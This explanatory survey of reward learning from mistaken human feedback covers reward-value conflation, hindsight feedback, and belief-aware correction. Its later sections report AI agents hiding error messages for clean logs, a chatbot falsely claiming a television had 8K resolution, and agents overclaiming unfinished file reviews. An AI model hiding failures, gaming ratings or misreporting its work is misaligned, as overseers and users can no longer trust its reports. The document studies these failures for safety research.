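The person wants the agent to keep moving around the loop. One trip takes 102 steps on average, with 100 in the common state, one at the means and one at the goal. The agent earns 20 at the goal and loses 1 at the means, for a total of 19 per trip, or about 0.19 a step. An agent that never leaves the common state earns 0. The worst policy is to go to the means and stay there, which earns −1 at every step.

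Suppose the learned reward function is correct except that it gives a reward of 1 at the means, because people like to see the agent there. The goal still gives 20, but the agent can collect that only once every 102 steps. Under this function, the loop yields 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 a step, while staying at the means yields 1 a step. An agent trained on it will therefore go to the means and never leave, which is the worst possible policy by the person's standards.

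A little conflation is enough to produce this. The means are one step from the goal, so their anticipated reward is about 18.6 higher than that of the common state. A mixture with 10% anticipated reward gives a reward of 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18.6, or about 0.96, at the means. Staying there is better than following the loop once the reward there exceeds about 0.2, which happens at about 6% conflation.

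Marklund and colleagues prove that in this three-state example, any degree of conflation, however small, gives the agent the worst policy if the goal's reward is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. If the program learned only from one-step comparisons, a 1% chance of leaving the common state and any goal reward above about 1.01 are enough. The loop is worth running only if the goal's reward is more than 1, so in that case the learned reward function fails for almost every reward that makes the loop worthwhile.

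They expect the same failure in other environments that meet two conditions:

- Some states offer high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have high anticipated reward and the agent can visit them often, but their actual reward is well below average.

They have not proved that these conditions are enough, and leave a more general theorem to future work. They also say their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward function is unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V. The 6% figure comes from one set of numbers in one small example, so it can't be taken as a tolerance for real systems.

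Ibarz and colleagues saw something similar in 2018 when they used human feedback to train agents on Atari games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player uses a ladder to get a key. Their agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Finishing the level ends the game, so the agent could collect the reward for finishing only once, but it could keep collecting the learned reward for being on the ladder.

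Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists may ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, and then for longer and longer. If the AI learned its reward function from people's choices between transcripts of such sessions, it would probably get reward each time a patient held out for a minute. A cured patient would leave and the reward would stop, so the AI could get the most reward by asking for one minute at every session and never two. A careful company would notice and fix this, but Marklund and colleagues expect the AI might then settle on some other intermediate step.

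### Recovering the goal from mistaken choices

Marklund and Van Roy address this by learning r and V together, fitting the formula that includes anticipated reward. The two can be separated using comparisons in which both segments end in the same state, because V is then the same for both and cancels. For example, if two weeks leave Alice in exactly the same health, they differ only in what she ate, so her choice between them shows which food she enjoys more.

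They prove that, with enough comparisons, this method recovers the person's goals even if the person's beliefs about the future are false. The proof needs two main assumptions:

- Adding up rewards correctly represents the person's preferences between possible futures that go on forever.
- The person has one consistent picture of how the agent and the world will behave after any segment. They prefer one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future that this picture attaches to it.

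The person's picture of how the world works can be inaccurate, but the person must believe that no segment permanently changes the long-run average. Someone who thinks a single decision could leave an orchard permanently better or worse off doesn't meet this condition. The person must also see what happened during the segment, since misjudging what has already happened raises a separate problem.

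Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One understood the grid correctly. The other believed the robot could walk through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so every corner seemed close to the goal. The two made different choices, but the program recovered the same reward function from both.

Learning took roughly 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. That is 600 comparisons for each cell of a very small world. The researchers had made the task harder by removing all pairs of segments that ended in the same state, and learning was faster when they used only such pairs. It was slower when anticipated reward was large compared with the rewards inside the segments, as it would be for a person who cares mostly about distant consequences.

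This result is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that behaviour alone cannot reveal what a person wants, because Marklund and Van Roy assume a particular link between what people want and what they choose. Their simulated people also followed the formula exactly. Marklund and Van Roy do have one advantage over an observer who sees only actions, because the person judges segments that show some of the results.

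The guarantee fails if people judge segments differently. Knox and colleagues proposed, for example, that people judge how far each action falls short of the best action available. A reward function built on this measure can avoid the trap in the three-state example. The best action scores 0 in every state and staying at the means scores about −1.19 per step, so the agent keeps moving.

But this measure relies on the person's beliefs being right. Someone who thinks the robot can walk through the left wall and come out beside the treasure will rate walking into that wall as an excellent move. A program that correctly treats the wall as solid, and assumes the person does too, will infer that the person likes to see the robot walk into walls. Marklund and Van Roy show that their own method can also learn the wrong goal if people judge actions this way and have false beliefs.

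### How people judge a segment

How people make these comparisons therefore matters, and they don't seem to have one fixed method. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people the rules and rewards of a simple delivery game and then asked them to compare segments of play. All participants learned the same reward function, so differences between groups came from how they applied it.

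In one experiment, with about 40 people in each group, some participants saw each segment's sum of rewards, and others saw how far the segment fell short of the best possible play. The researchers did not tell anyone to use these numbers, but each group's choices moved towards the measure it saw. Training people to use one of the measures also shifted their choices towards it. In a different game, those trained to add up rewards still did so, but those trained to compare play with the best possible did not. The researchers suspect that the harder calculation had tired them out. Rewording the question also helped, but only in some of the settings tested.

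A developer could use these findings to bring people's choices closer to whatever model the program assumes. The findings also show that two sets of comparisons can differ a lot even when everyone who made them wanted the same thing.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most chatbot training compares single responses rather than long sequences of actions, which largely removes the difference between the models. An agent that acts only once also has no intermediate state to get stuck in. But someone who rates a single piece of advice still has to guess how it will turn out, and that guess will affect the rating.

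### Beliefs about what the agent can do

An evaluator has to predict how capable the agent will be after training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver. But if an evaluator prefers it because they expect perfect driving, and the trained car drives clumsily, the car may go over the edge. An evaluator who underestimates the car's skill will make it take the longer road unnecessarily.

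Both evaluators want the car to arrive quickly and in one piece. They disagree only about how well it will drive.

Dandekar and colleagues propose a model in which people have a particular level of skill in mind when they compare segments. Let π be the behaviour that the evaluator expects from the trained agent, and let A^π(s, a) be how much better or worse action a is in state s than what that agent would do on average. The evaluator picks h over h′ with probability

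P(h over h′) = σ( α · [Σ γ^t · A^π(s_t, a_t) − Σ γ^t · A^π(s′_t, a′_t)] )

γ is slightly below 1 and makes later steps count for less. α measures how consistently the person picks the higher score. The formula is the same as for judging actions against perfect play, except that the evaluator compares the actions with what they think this agent would do.

In this theory, the ideal evaluator has beliefs that lead to the best agent that training could produce from the available comparisons. If another evaluator's estimate of how good an action is differs from the ideal one by at most δ, the trained agent's total reward falls short of the best achievable by at most δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 1 in the estimate could reduce the agent's total reward by as much as 100.

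That is a worst case, in which the agent meets the misjudged situation at every step. A mistake about a situation that rarely comes up does much less harm. The proof also assumes that evaluators never choose at random, that they compare single steps, and that the agent learns each state separately and obeys every preference. A neural network does not learn each state separately, because a change meant for one situation can affect its behaviour in others.

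The researchers then trained agents on a seven-by-seven grid with a goal worth 200 and two cliffs worth −200 each. The agents moved at random on a fixed share of steps, and simulated evaluators assumed a value for that share, which could be wrong. The table shows the trained agents' average reward.

| Random moves the evaluator assumed | Agent: 0% random | Agent: 10% random | Agent: 30% random | Agent: 50% random |
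|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Three of the four agents did best when the evaluator had correct beliefs about them. The agent that moved at random 10% of the time did better when the evaluator assumed it was perfect. Beliefs that were more accurate but still wrong did not always help, either. For the clumsiest agent, an evaluator who assumed 10% random moves did more harm than one who assumed none. The experiment supports telling evaluators what an agent can do, but it does not show that every small correction to their beliefs will improve the agent.

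To test whether such beliefs affect real people, Dandekar and colleagues asked participants to compare 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each pair showed legal driving, faster in one video and more cautious in the other. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well and overtake safely, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. The researchers recruited 259 people and analysed 138 of them, 46 in each group, after checking for attention and making the groups equal in size.

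People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more often than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means no overlap between the groups. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others. The analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence.

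Watching a crash might make people more cautious about driving in general, whatever they think of this car. The researchers tried to address this by asking which skills the car still needed to learn, and the group that had seen the crash expressed more concern about its abilities. Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, one group is unlikely to have cared more about safety from the start. A reward model trained on their answers would still represent the people who had seen the crash as more averse to risk.

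Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing evaluators typical examples of the agent's current behaviour, and updating these as training goes on. They warn that a developer could manipulate evaluators with the same method by leaving out the agent's failures. They have not yet trained an agent on human comparisons to check whether better-informed evaluators produce a better agent.

### Waiting for the outcome

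Another approach is to ask people for feedback only after they know how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this matters especially for AI systems that give advice, because the advice affects what the evaluator expects. A chatbot rated as soon as a conversation ends can improve its ratings by making people too optimistic.

They tested this with a simulated shopping assistant. The customer had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and a choice of three products. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. Another language model played the customers and compared the conversations. In one version of the training, it compared them immediately. In the other, it was first told whether the product the customer bought met the requirement.

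In one test, the cheapest television cost $1,010, and its listing did not mention the resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that the television had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a $1,438 television that did have 8K resolution.

Liang and colleagues scored each purchase at −1 if the product failed the requirement. If it met the requirement, the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0. After training on immediate feedback, one small model received ratings of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' purchases scored −0.71 on average. With hindsight training, its ratings were only 0.41, but the purchases scored 0.18.

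The researchers then ran a study with 200 people, half of whom used each kind of chatbot.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Right after the conversation, people liked the two chatbots about equally. A developer with only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer one to the other.

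Hindsight helps because it leaves less for the evaluator to predict. In Marklund and Van Roy's formula, showing more of the consequences lengthens the segment, so V has less to cover. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much the unseen future can change the gap between two scores. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts for 10% less than the one before, the limit is 9 when the evaluator sees no consequences, about 1.1 when the evaluator sees 20 steps, and less than 0.05 at 50 steps.

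Shopping suits this method well, because a customer soon finds out whether a television has the right resolution. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer and more complicated chains of consequences would need more flexible simulation. Their participants were also shopping to meet requirements the researchers had given them, and they chose from a short list of questions with prepared answers.

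Feedback based on outcomes can also mislead a program when those outcomes are uncertain. At a 25% chance of frost, the commercial grower should pay for protection, but an evaluator who always picked whichever action turned out better would choose no protection on three nights out of four. To learn from this feedback that protection is worth paying for, the program also needs to know how much better or worse each outcome was.

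Waiting for real outcomes is often slow or dangerous, so Liang and colleagues have an AI's world model simulate them. They point out that the chatbot cannot improve its ratings by distorting the simulation, because the simulated facts do not depend on what it told the customer. Even a small, less accurate model gave most of the benefit, with purchases scoring 0.12 instead of 0.18.

Errors in the simulation still affect what the chatbot learns. Suppose the true chance of frost is 5%, as the commercial grower believes, but the simulation produces frost on 25% of nights. Evaluators who score each outcome by its cost will then reward advice to run the sprinklers, even though protection costs twice as much as it saves at the true frost rate. The training has then replaced the grower's correct forecast with the AI's mistaken one.

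## When evaluators are mistaken about what the AI did

In 2017, OpenAI researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched videos of its attempts. Lang and Forré recount that the evaluators sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, and gave those attempts good ratings. The evaluators shared the researchers' goal but were wrong about what the hand had done.

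Evaluators can be mistaken about what an AI system has already done, which Liang and colleagues distinguish from being mistaken about what will follow. This is an easy mistake to make because evaluators often see only part of the system's work, such as a video from one angle or a final summary. They infer the rest and rate what they believe happened, but training applies their rating to what the system actually did. The system therefore learns to do whatever looks good to the evaluator, which may include holding a hand in front of a ball so that it appears to be grasping it.

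### A clean log

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse an AI agent that installs software while the evaluator reads only the log. The agent can add a short command that hides error messages. Suppose the evaluator values a successful installation at 10, a failure with a visible error at −5, and a failure with a hidden error at −6, because the evaluator would rather know when an installation fails.

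In the simplest version, a clean log means either a success or a hidden failure. If the evaluator thinks it means success with probability b, the clean log seems to be worth

10b − 6(1 − b) = 16b − 6

This is better than −5 whenever b is above 1/16, so even an evaluator who suspects that nine in ten clean logs have a hidden failure behind them will prefer a clean log to an accurate error message.

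In Lang and colleagues' own version, the agent installs the driver for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, software that lets programs run calculations on the card. The log always shows a successful installation, so if CUDA doesn't appear in it, the agent either skipped CUDA, which is worth 0, or tried, failed and hid the error, which is worth −6. An evaluator who thinks these equally likely values such a log at −3, which is better than the −5 for a failure that the log shows. The evaluator prefers the visible failure only if they put the probability of a hidden error above 5/6.

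### The return as the evaluator perceives it

Lang and colleagues write the evaluator's beliefs as a matrix. Each row is something the evaluator might see, each column is something that might have happened, and each entry is the probability the evaluator gives to that history after seeing that log. This is a simplified matrix for the evaluator who is 50% suspicious:

| Log entry about CUDA | Installed | Failed, error shown | Failed, error hidden | Skipped |
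|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Error | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The return of a history is the total reward in it. Here the four returns are 10, −5, −6 and 0, leaving out the driver, which the agent installs in every case. Multiplying each row by these returns and adding up gives the return as the evaluator perceives it, which is 10, −5 or −3 depending on the log. In general, for a history s,

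G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

where O(s) is the log that s produces, B is the evaluator's belief about which history s′ lies behind that log, and G is the true return.

Standard reward learning assumes that the evaluator saw everything. Lang and colleagues prove that if each history always produces the same log, then with unlimited comparisons this method favours the behaviour with the highest average return as perceived by the evaluator.

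| What the agent does | True average return | Perceived average return |
|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA and shows any error | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides any error | 2 | 3.5 |
| Skips CUDA | 0 | −3 |

Training will teach the agent to hide errors, although the evaluator would be better off if it showed them.

### Hiding failures and paying to look good

The overestimation error of a history is the amount by which its perceived return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which the perceived return falls short of the true return, or zero if it doesn't. For an agent that hides errors, the average overestimation error is 3.5 − 2 = 1.5. For an agent that skips CUDA, the overestimation error is 0 and the underestimation error is 3.

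Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two kinds of failure, both measured against the truly best behaviour:

- In deceptive inflation, the evaluator overestimates the agent more, and its perceived return is higher.
- In overjustification, the evaluator underestimates the agent less, but its true return is lower.

The paper's main theorem is that when partial observation makes training choose an inferior behaviour over the best one, the chosen behaviour must show at least one of these failures. Perceived return minus true return always equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. The chosen behaviour looks better than the best one but is worse, so this difference must be larger for the chosen behaviour. That can happen only if its overestimation is higher, its underestimation is lower, or both.

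This definition of deception does not require the agent to intend to mislead anyone. The robot hand could meet the definition by chance at first, and training would then make the behaviour more common.

Lang and colleagues compare overjustification, which is less familiar, to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly hour with an advisor describing last week's work. The advisor ends up better informed, but they have no time left to plan the next steps. In the installation example, suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing and the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means a hidden error. The agent should skip CUDA, for a return of 0, but the evaluator would estimate that return at −5.4. Trying openly yields −3.5, which the evaluator estimates correctly. The agent therefore learns in training to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding an error.

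A second example shows that too much trust and too much suspicion can both cause problems. The agent has installed the programming language Python and may add NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the log mentions only errors, so a log with no errors may mean that NumPy was installed. The agent can also produce a long log that confirms a success but annoys the evaluator. A success is worth 5 with the default log and 4 with the long log, a failure is worth −1, and skipping NumPy is worth 0. Attempts to install NumPy succeed half the time.

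If the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means success, skipping NumPy seems to be worth 4.5, and the agent learns to skip it. This counts as both failures, because the evaluator overestimates the skipped installation and slightly underestimates the quiet successes that it replaces. If the evaluator is only 10% sure, the agent learns to install NumPy with the long log. The agent's choice changes at 30%. Standard training never leads the agent to choose the quiet installation, which is the best option, at any level of trust.

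Seeing only part of the work would do no harm on average if the evaluator knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly. If the agent always hid its errors, such an evaluator would value every silent log at −6, and the agent would gain nothing by hiding them. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Real evaluators may grow more suspicious over time, but until their beliefs catch up with the agent's behavior, training can teach the agent to exploit those beliefs.

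### Evidence from trained models

The first experiments with language models are now mostly of historical interest. In 2024, Denison and colleagues showed a model altering a file to convince a simulated evaluator that the model had completed a checklist. The same year, Wen and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback could mislead people into overrating the models' performance when those people lacked the time or skill to check answers and programs.

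Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, rewarded three small language models for correct answers, regardless of method. The models' use of a forbidden source of answers rose from under 1% to more than 99%. This shows how strongly training can favour conduct that the reward ignores, but the change did not require a human evaluator to form a false belief.

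False reports of completed work are closer to the installation example. For *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve AI models to review sets of files and recorded which files they opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. Of the reports on these incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading because they claimed to cover everything or didn't mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file.

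A user who believed these reports would overrate the work, as Lang and colleagues' theory predicts. But Smyth and colleagues did not test whether training on mistaken feedback caused the false claims. They suggest two possible explanations. Evaluators may rate a false claim of complete work above an honest admission of incomplete work. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported, so training never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. Smyth and colleagues designed their files to require thorough reading, so the percentages do not apply to AI work in general.

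Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes similar behaviour from first-hand experience, including agents that play down problems or claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. It calls this behaviour misalignment in a "mundane behavioral sense". The installation example shows that an evaluator with the right goal can still train an AI to behave this way.

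Replacing the human evaluator with an AI one may not help. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested whether five AI judges could detect agents' false claims of success. On one set of customer-service and similar tasks, none scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, while a simple detector based on word frequencies scored 0.83. The judges relied on signs such as confident closing language instead of checking what had changed.

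### What feedback reveals when the beliefs are known

A developer who knew that the evaluators thought the robot hand was holding the ball could treat their good ratings as approval of holding the ball. Lang and colleagues ask how much this kind of correction can recover, assuming the developer knows the whole belief matrix and has unlimited comparisons.

A change to the true return would not affect the evaluator's feedback if, for every log, the change averages to zero over the histories that the evaluator thinks could have produced that log. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity, counting only those that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. They prove that feedback determines the true return up to this ambiguity and a harmless constant.

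In the CUDA example, the feedback remains ambiguous even to a program that knows exactly what the evaluator believes. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had set errors to be hidden. If the evaluator thinks the two cases equally likely, their feedback reveals only the average worth of the two kinds of success. That average is 10 if both are worth 10, but also if success is worth 110 with errors set to be hidden and −90 otherwise. A program that settled on the second pair of values would train the agent to hide errors every time.

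The ambiguity can be resolved in the NumPy example. The evaluator cannot tell a quiet success from a skipped installation, but the value of skipping can be inferred from other logs. The difference in value between an agent that does nothing and one that fails immediately is the penalty for a failure. Adding that penalty back to the value of installing Python and then failing to install NumPy gives the value of installing Python and stopping. On the scale used above, skipping NumPy is worth 0. If the evaluator values silence at 4.5 and is 90% sure that it means success, a quiet success must be worth 4.5/0.9 = 5.

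A developer will know the evaluator's beliefs only roughly. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. The size of the effect varies. If the evaluator's trust is 90% and the developer assumes 85%, the inferred worth of a quiet success rises from 5 to about 5.3. If trust is 10% and the developer assumes 5%, the inferred worth doubles from 5 to 10.

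Lang and colleagues tried the correction on a simulated evaluator, using its exact choice probabilities for 28 pairs of histories. The table compares standard reward learning with learning that accounts for the evaluator's beliefs.

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief about silence | Standard learning | Learning with known beliefs | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden error | Hides errors | Hides errors | Shows errors |
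| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden error | Installs, shows errors | Skips CUDA | Skips CUDA |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% success | Skips NumPy | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% success | Installs with long log | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |

Standard learning failed in all four cases. Knowing the evaluators' beliefs fixed three of them, and the remaining one still failed because of the ambiguity. The same ambiguity was present in the second case, where Lang and colleagues attributed the correct result to luck.

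The experiment confirms that the mathematics works when its assumptions hold, but not that anyone could write down a real person's belief matrix. An agent's log may have thousands of lines, and people don't assign probabilities to every sequence of events that could have produced it.

Developers could avoid some of the problem by paying evaluators to inspect the full record of some tasks. Evaluators could also question the AI about what they can't see, but they would need a way to get truthful answers.

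### Beliefs as strengths of features

Lang and Forré replace probabilities over whole histories with a model closer to how people think, in which an evaluator judges behaviour by a limited number of features, such as whether code is simple or contains a security flaw. The evaluator's belief is a list of numbers, one for each feature, showing how strongly it seems to be present. The evaluator's rating is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by how much they like the feature.

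In one example, a child rates four stories. The developer knows how strongly the child perceives each feature, but not how much the child likes it.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Subtracting twice the second row from the fourth shows that a non-linear plot is worth 2 to the child. Moral lessons are then worth −1, scariness 1 and rule-breaking −2. From these four ratings, the developer can predict how the child would rate any other story whose features the developer knows.

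A belief model is complete when feedback leaves no ambiguity about the true return. One way to ensure this is to show the evaluator enough examples that the true features of every possible behaviour are a weighted combination of the features the evaluator perceived in those examples. Prior knowledge can also remove ambiguity. If the developer knew the child liked scariness exactly as much as they disliked moral lessons, the third story would be unnecessary.

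An evaluator can make mistakes without making the model incomplete. Suppose valid code is worth 10 to a programmer and a security flaw is worth −50. The programmer misses a flaw in one sample and rates that sample 10. A developer who knows about the oversight won't conclude that the programmer likes flaws. But if the programmer noticed no flaws in any of the samples, the ratings fit a value of −50 or +50 for a flaw equally well. If the programmer then notices a flaw in one additional sample and rates that sample −40, the developer can infer that a flaw is worth −50, even if the programmer still misses the first one.

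More generally, the evaluator must sometimes believe they have seen each kind of bad behaviour the system might produce. Under the theory, even a false alarm would be enough, because the rating would show how much the evaluator disliked what they thought they saw, though the developer would still have to know what the evaluator thought that was.

### When nobody knows the exact beliefs

No one has a full list of the features people care about, so Lang and Forré look for a substitute for the evaluator's true belief model. A substitute covers the true model if it can represent every pairing of true return and feedback that the true model can. They prove that if the substitute is also complete, any rewards that reproduce the evaluator's feedback in it will give the correct return. The substitute is at least as ambiguous as the true model.

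Coverage is guaranteed if each of the evaluator's features is a weighted sum of the substitute's features. The same weights must work both for what happened and for what the evaluator believes happened, but the developer doesn't need to know them.

Lang and Forré suggest that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, might supply such features. A foundation model internally represents its input as a long list of numbers. Researchers have found many human concepts by taking weighted sums of these numbers, sometimes using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. A linear translation is therefore plausible if the model is capable enough to detect everything the evaluator cares about.

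The proposal uses two versions of a foundation model:

1. One version stands in for the evaluator. It reads only what the evaluator saw, and a program learns which weights on its internal numbers predict the evaluator's ratings.
2. The other version reads the full record of what the AI did. The program applies the same weights to its internal numbers to estimate the true return.

The stand-in must miss the same things the evaluator does. If people miss things only because they lack information, the same model can do both jobs, as long as it also lacks that information when it acts as the stand-in. If people miss things that are in plain view, Lang and Forré suggest prompting the stand-in to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using an earlier, less capable version of the model.

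They call this the most speculative part of the proposal. A prompt may change what a model writes without changing what it represents internally, and earlier studies had found that a model's internal numbers can sometimes reveal whether a statement is true even when the model's output is false. Suppose the stand-in's internal numbers still reflect the security flaw that the programmer missed. The program would then receive a flaw paired with a good rating and could learn to reward flaws, which is the mistake the method was meant to prevent.

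The guarantee assumes that the evaluator gives each example a numerical rating, which creates a further difficulty when the feedback consists of comparisons. Comparisons leave a constant in the ratings unknown. This is harmless only if the total strength of all features is the same for every example, which isn't normally true of the internal numbers of foundation models.

Lang and Forré ran no experiments. They suggest starting with simulated evaluators whose features and beliefs are known, then checking whether a stand-in's internal features match what an evaluator perceives. They also leave open what happens if coverage is only approximate, or if people's values are not a simple sum over features. Li and colleagues argue that hand-specified belief models do not transfer to open-ended tasks, and instead train a second AI to search the full record for deception. This avoids modeling the evaluator's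 beliefs, but it works only if the record contains evidence of the deception and the second AI finds it.

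## Inferring a person's beliefs from what they do

Correcting for a person's mistaken beliefs requires some idea of what those beliefs are. An assistant that watches someone act can try to estimate their beliefs and goals together, which researchers call joint inference. It gives a probability to every combination of a goal g and a belief b. When the person takes an action a, it updates those probabilities:

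P(g, b | a) ∝ P(a | g, b) · P(g, b)

P(g, b) is the probability of the goal and belief together before the action, and P(a | g, b) is the chance that someone with that goal and belief would act this way. The sign ∝ means the assistant then rescales the results to add up to 1.

### Tea or coffee

Suppose a person walks into a kitchen wanting coffee (probability 0.7) or tea (probability 0.3), which are in different cupboards. The assistant thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the person knows which cupboard holds which, and a 0.2 chance that the person has the two mixed up. The person walks to the tea cupboard, opens it and takes nothing.

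| Goal | Belief on setting out | At first | After the walk | After taking nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Correct | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| Coffee | Swapped | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| Tea | Correct | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Tea | Swapped | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

The walk rules out the first and last rows, because in those cases the person would have gone to the other cupboard. That leaves 0.14 for coffee and 0.24 for tea, so the probability of tea is 0.24/0.38, or 0.63. An assistant that assumes the person's beliefs are true considers only the two "correct" rows and concludes with certainty that the person wants tea.

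Now suppose that people who find the drink they want take it 95% of the time, and people who find the wrong one leave it 95% of the time. If the person takes nothing, we multiply the coffee row by 0.95 and the tea row by 0.05, and the probability of tea falls to 0.08. The assistant that assumed the person's beliefs were true has already given coffee a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise, so it has to treat taking nothing as a change of mind.

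Opening the cupboard helps because the assistant knows what the person saw inside. If the tea and coffee had been in identical unlabelled tins, the person's choice of tin would not have depended on which drink they wanted, and the estimate would have stayed at 0.63.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the assistant has to assume the starting probabilities and the rule that people walk towards what they want. Different assumptions give different answers. If the assistant started with a 0.95 chance that the person knew what was in the cupboards, it would infer from the walk a 0.89 chance that they wanted tea. If it started with 0.7, it would infer a 0.5 chance, and if it started with 0.5, it would learn nothing about the goal from the walk.

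### Donuts, noodles and temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) was an early test of joint inference. Its program allowed for random noise and two systematic errors, false beliefs and giving in to temptation. It estimated what a person liked, what they believed, how strongly they favoured immediate rewards, whether they foresaw that they would give in, and how noisy their choices were.

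The people were figures on a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. In one case, the figure takes a long route to the café, past the noodle shop, which is closed. They may be avoiding a donut shop on the shorter route, or they may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. The program's conclusions about noodles therefore depend on its conclusions about beliefs. The route suggests that the figure likes noodles if they thought the shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if they knew it was closed.

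Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges:

- They asked 71 people to explain one of two routes, without saying what the figure knew. The program and the people agreed on the three leading explanations, and both put false beliefs and simple preferences ahead of temptation.
- Another 120 people learned that the figure knew all the facts and had previously shown a liking for the café. They rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation.
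- A further 50 people saw the same figure end up at a donut shop twice and at the café once. The program gave a 59% probability that the figure preferred the café, and 54% of the people thought so too.

The margin of error on the 54% includes an even split, so the last result is weak evidence that people look past the number of visits. The experiments also show only that the program's inferences somewhat resemble people's. Nobody could check whether either set of inferences was right, because the figures had no real preferences. The paper calls for a better standard than human guesses.

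### Learning how someone thinks the controls work

A false belief about what one's actions do can affect every action a person takes. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied this with Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Beginners often crash, and seem to play as though gravity were weaker than it is. An observer who assumed they understood the game's physics might conclude that they wanted to crash.

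Their method first watches a person pursue known goals, which reveals the person's beliefs, and then uses those beliefs to interpret what the person does when the goal is unknown. It has six steps:

1. Record the person's actions on several tasks with known rewards, such as landing at nine different sites.
2. Set up an adjustable model, T, of what the person thinks each action will do. T is the same for every task, because only the goal changes.
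3. For each task i, give every action a in every state s a score, Q_i(s, a). Assume that the person picks each action with probability proportional to e^Q.
4. Require the scores to be those of a good planner who believes T:
   Q_i(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [R_i(s, a, s′) + γV_i(s′)], where V_i(s) = log Σ e^(Q_i(s, a)).
   The first sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the second over actions. R_i is the known reward, and γ discounts later rewards as before.
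5. Adjust T and the scores together so that the recorded actions become as probable as possible, with a penalty for breaking the rule in step 4.
6. Use the resulting T on tasks where the goal is unknown.

Only the person's choices carry information about T, their beliefs about how actions change the world. A program normally learns physics by observing what follows each action, but here the person expected something else to follow. The first step needs several tasks because very different beliefs could explain the person's choices in a single task. If the person were only ever trying to reach one spot, the program could conclude that they think every button leads straight there.

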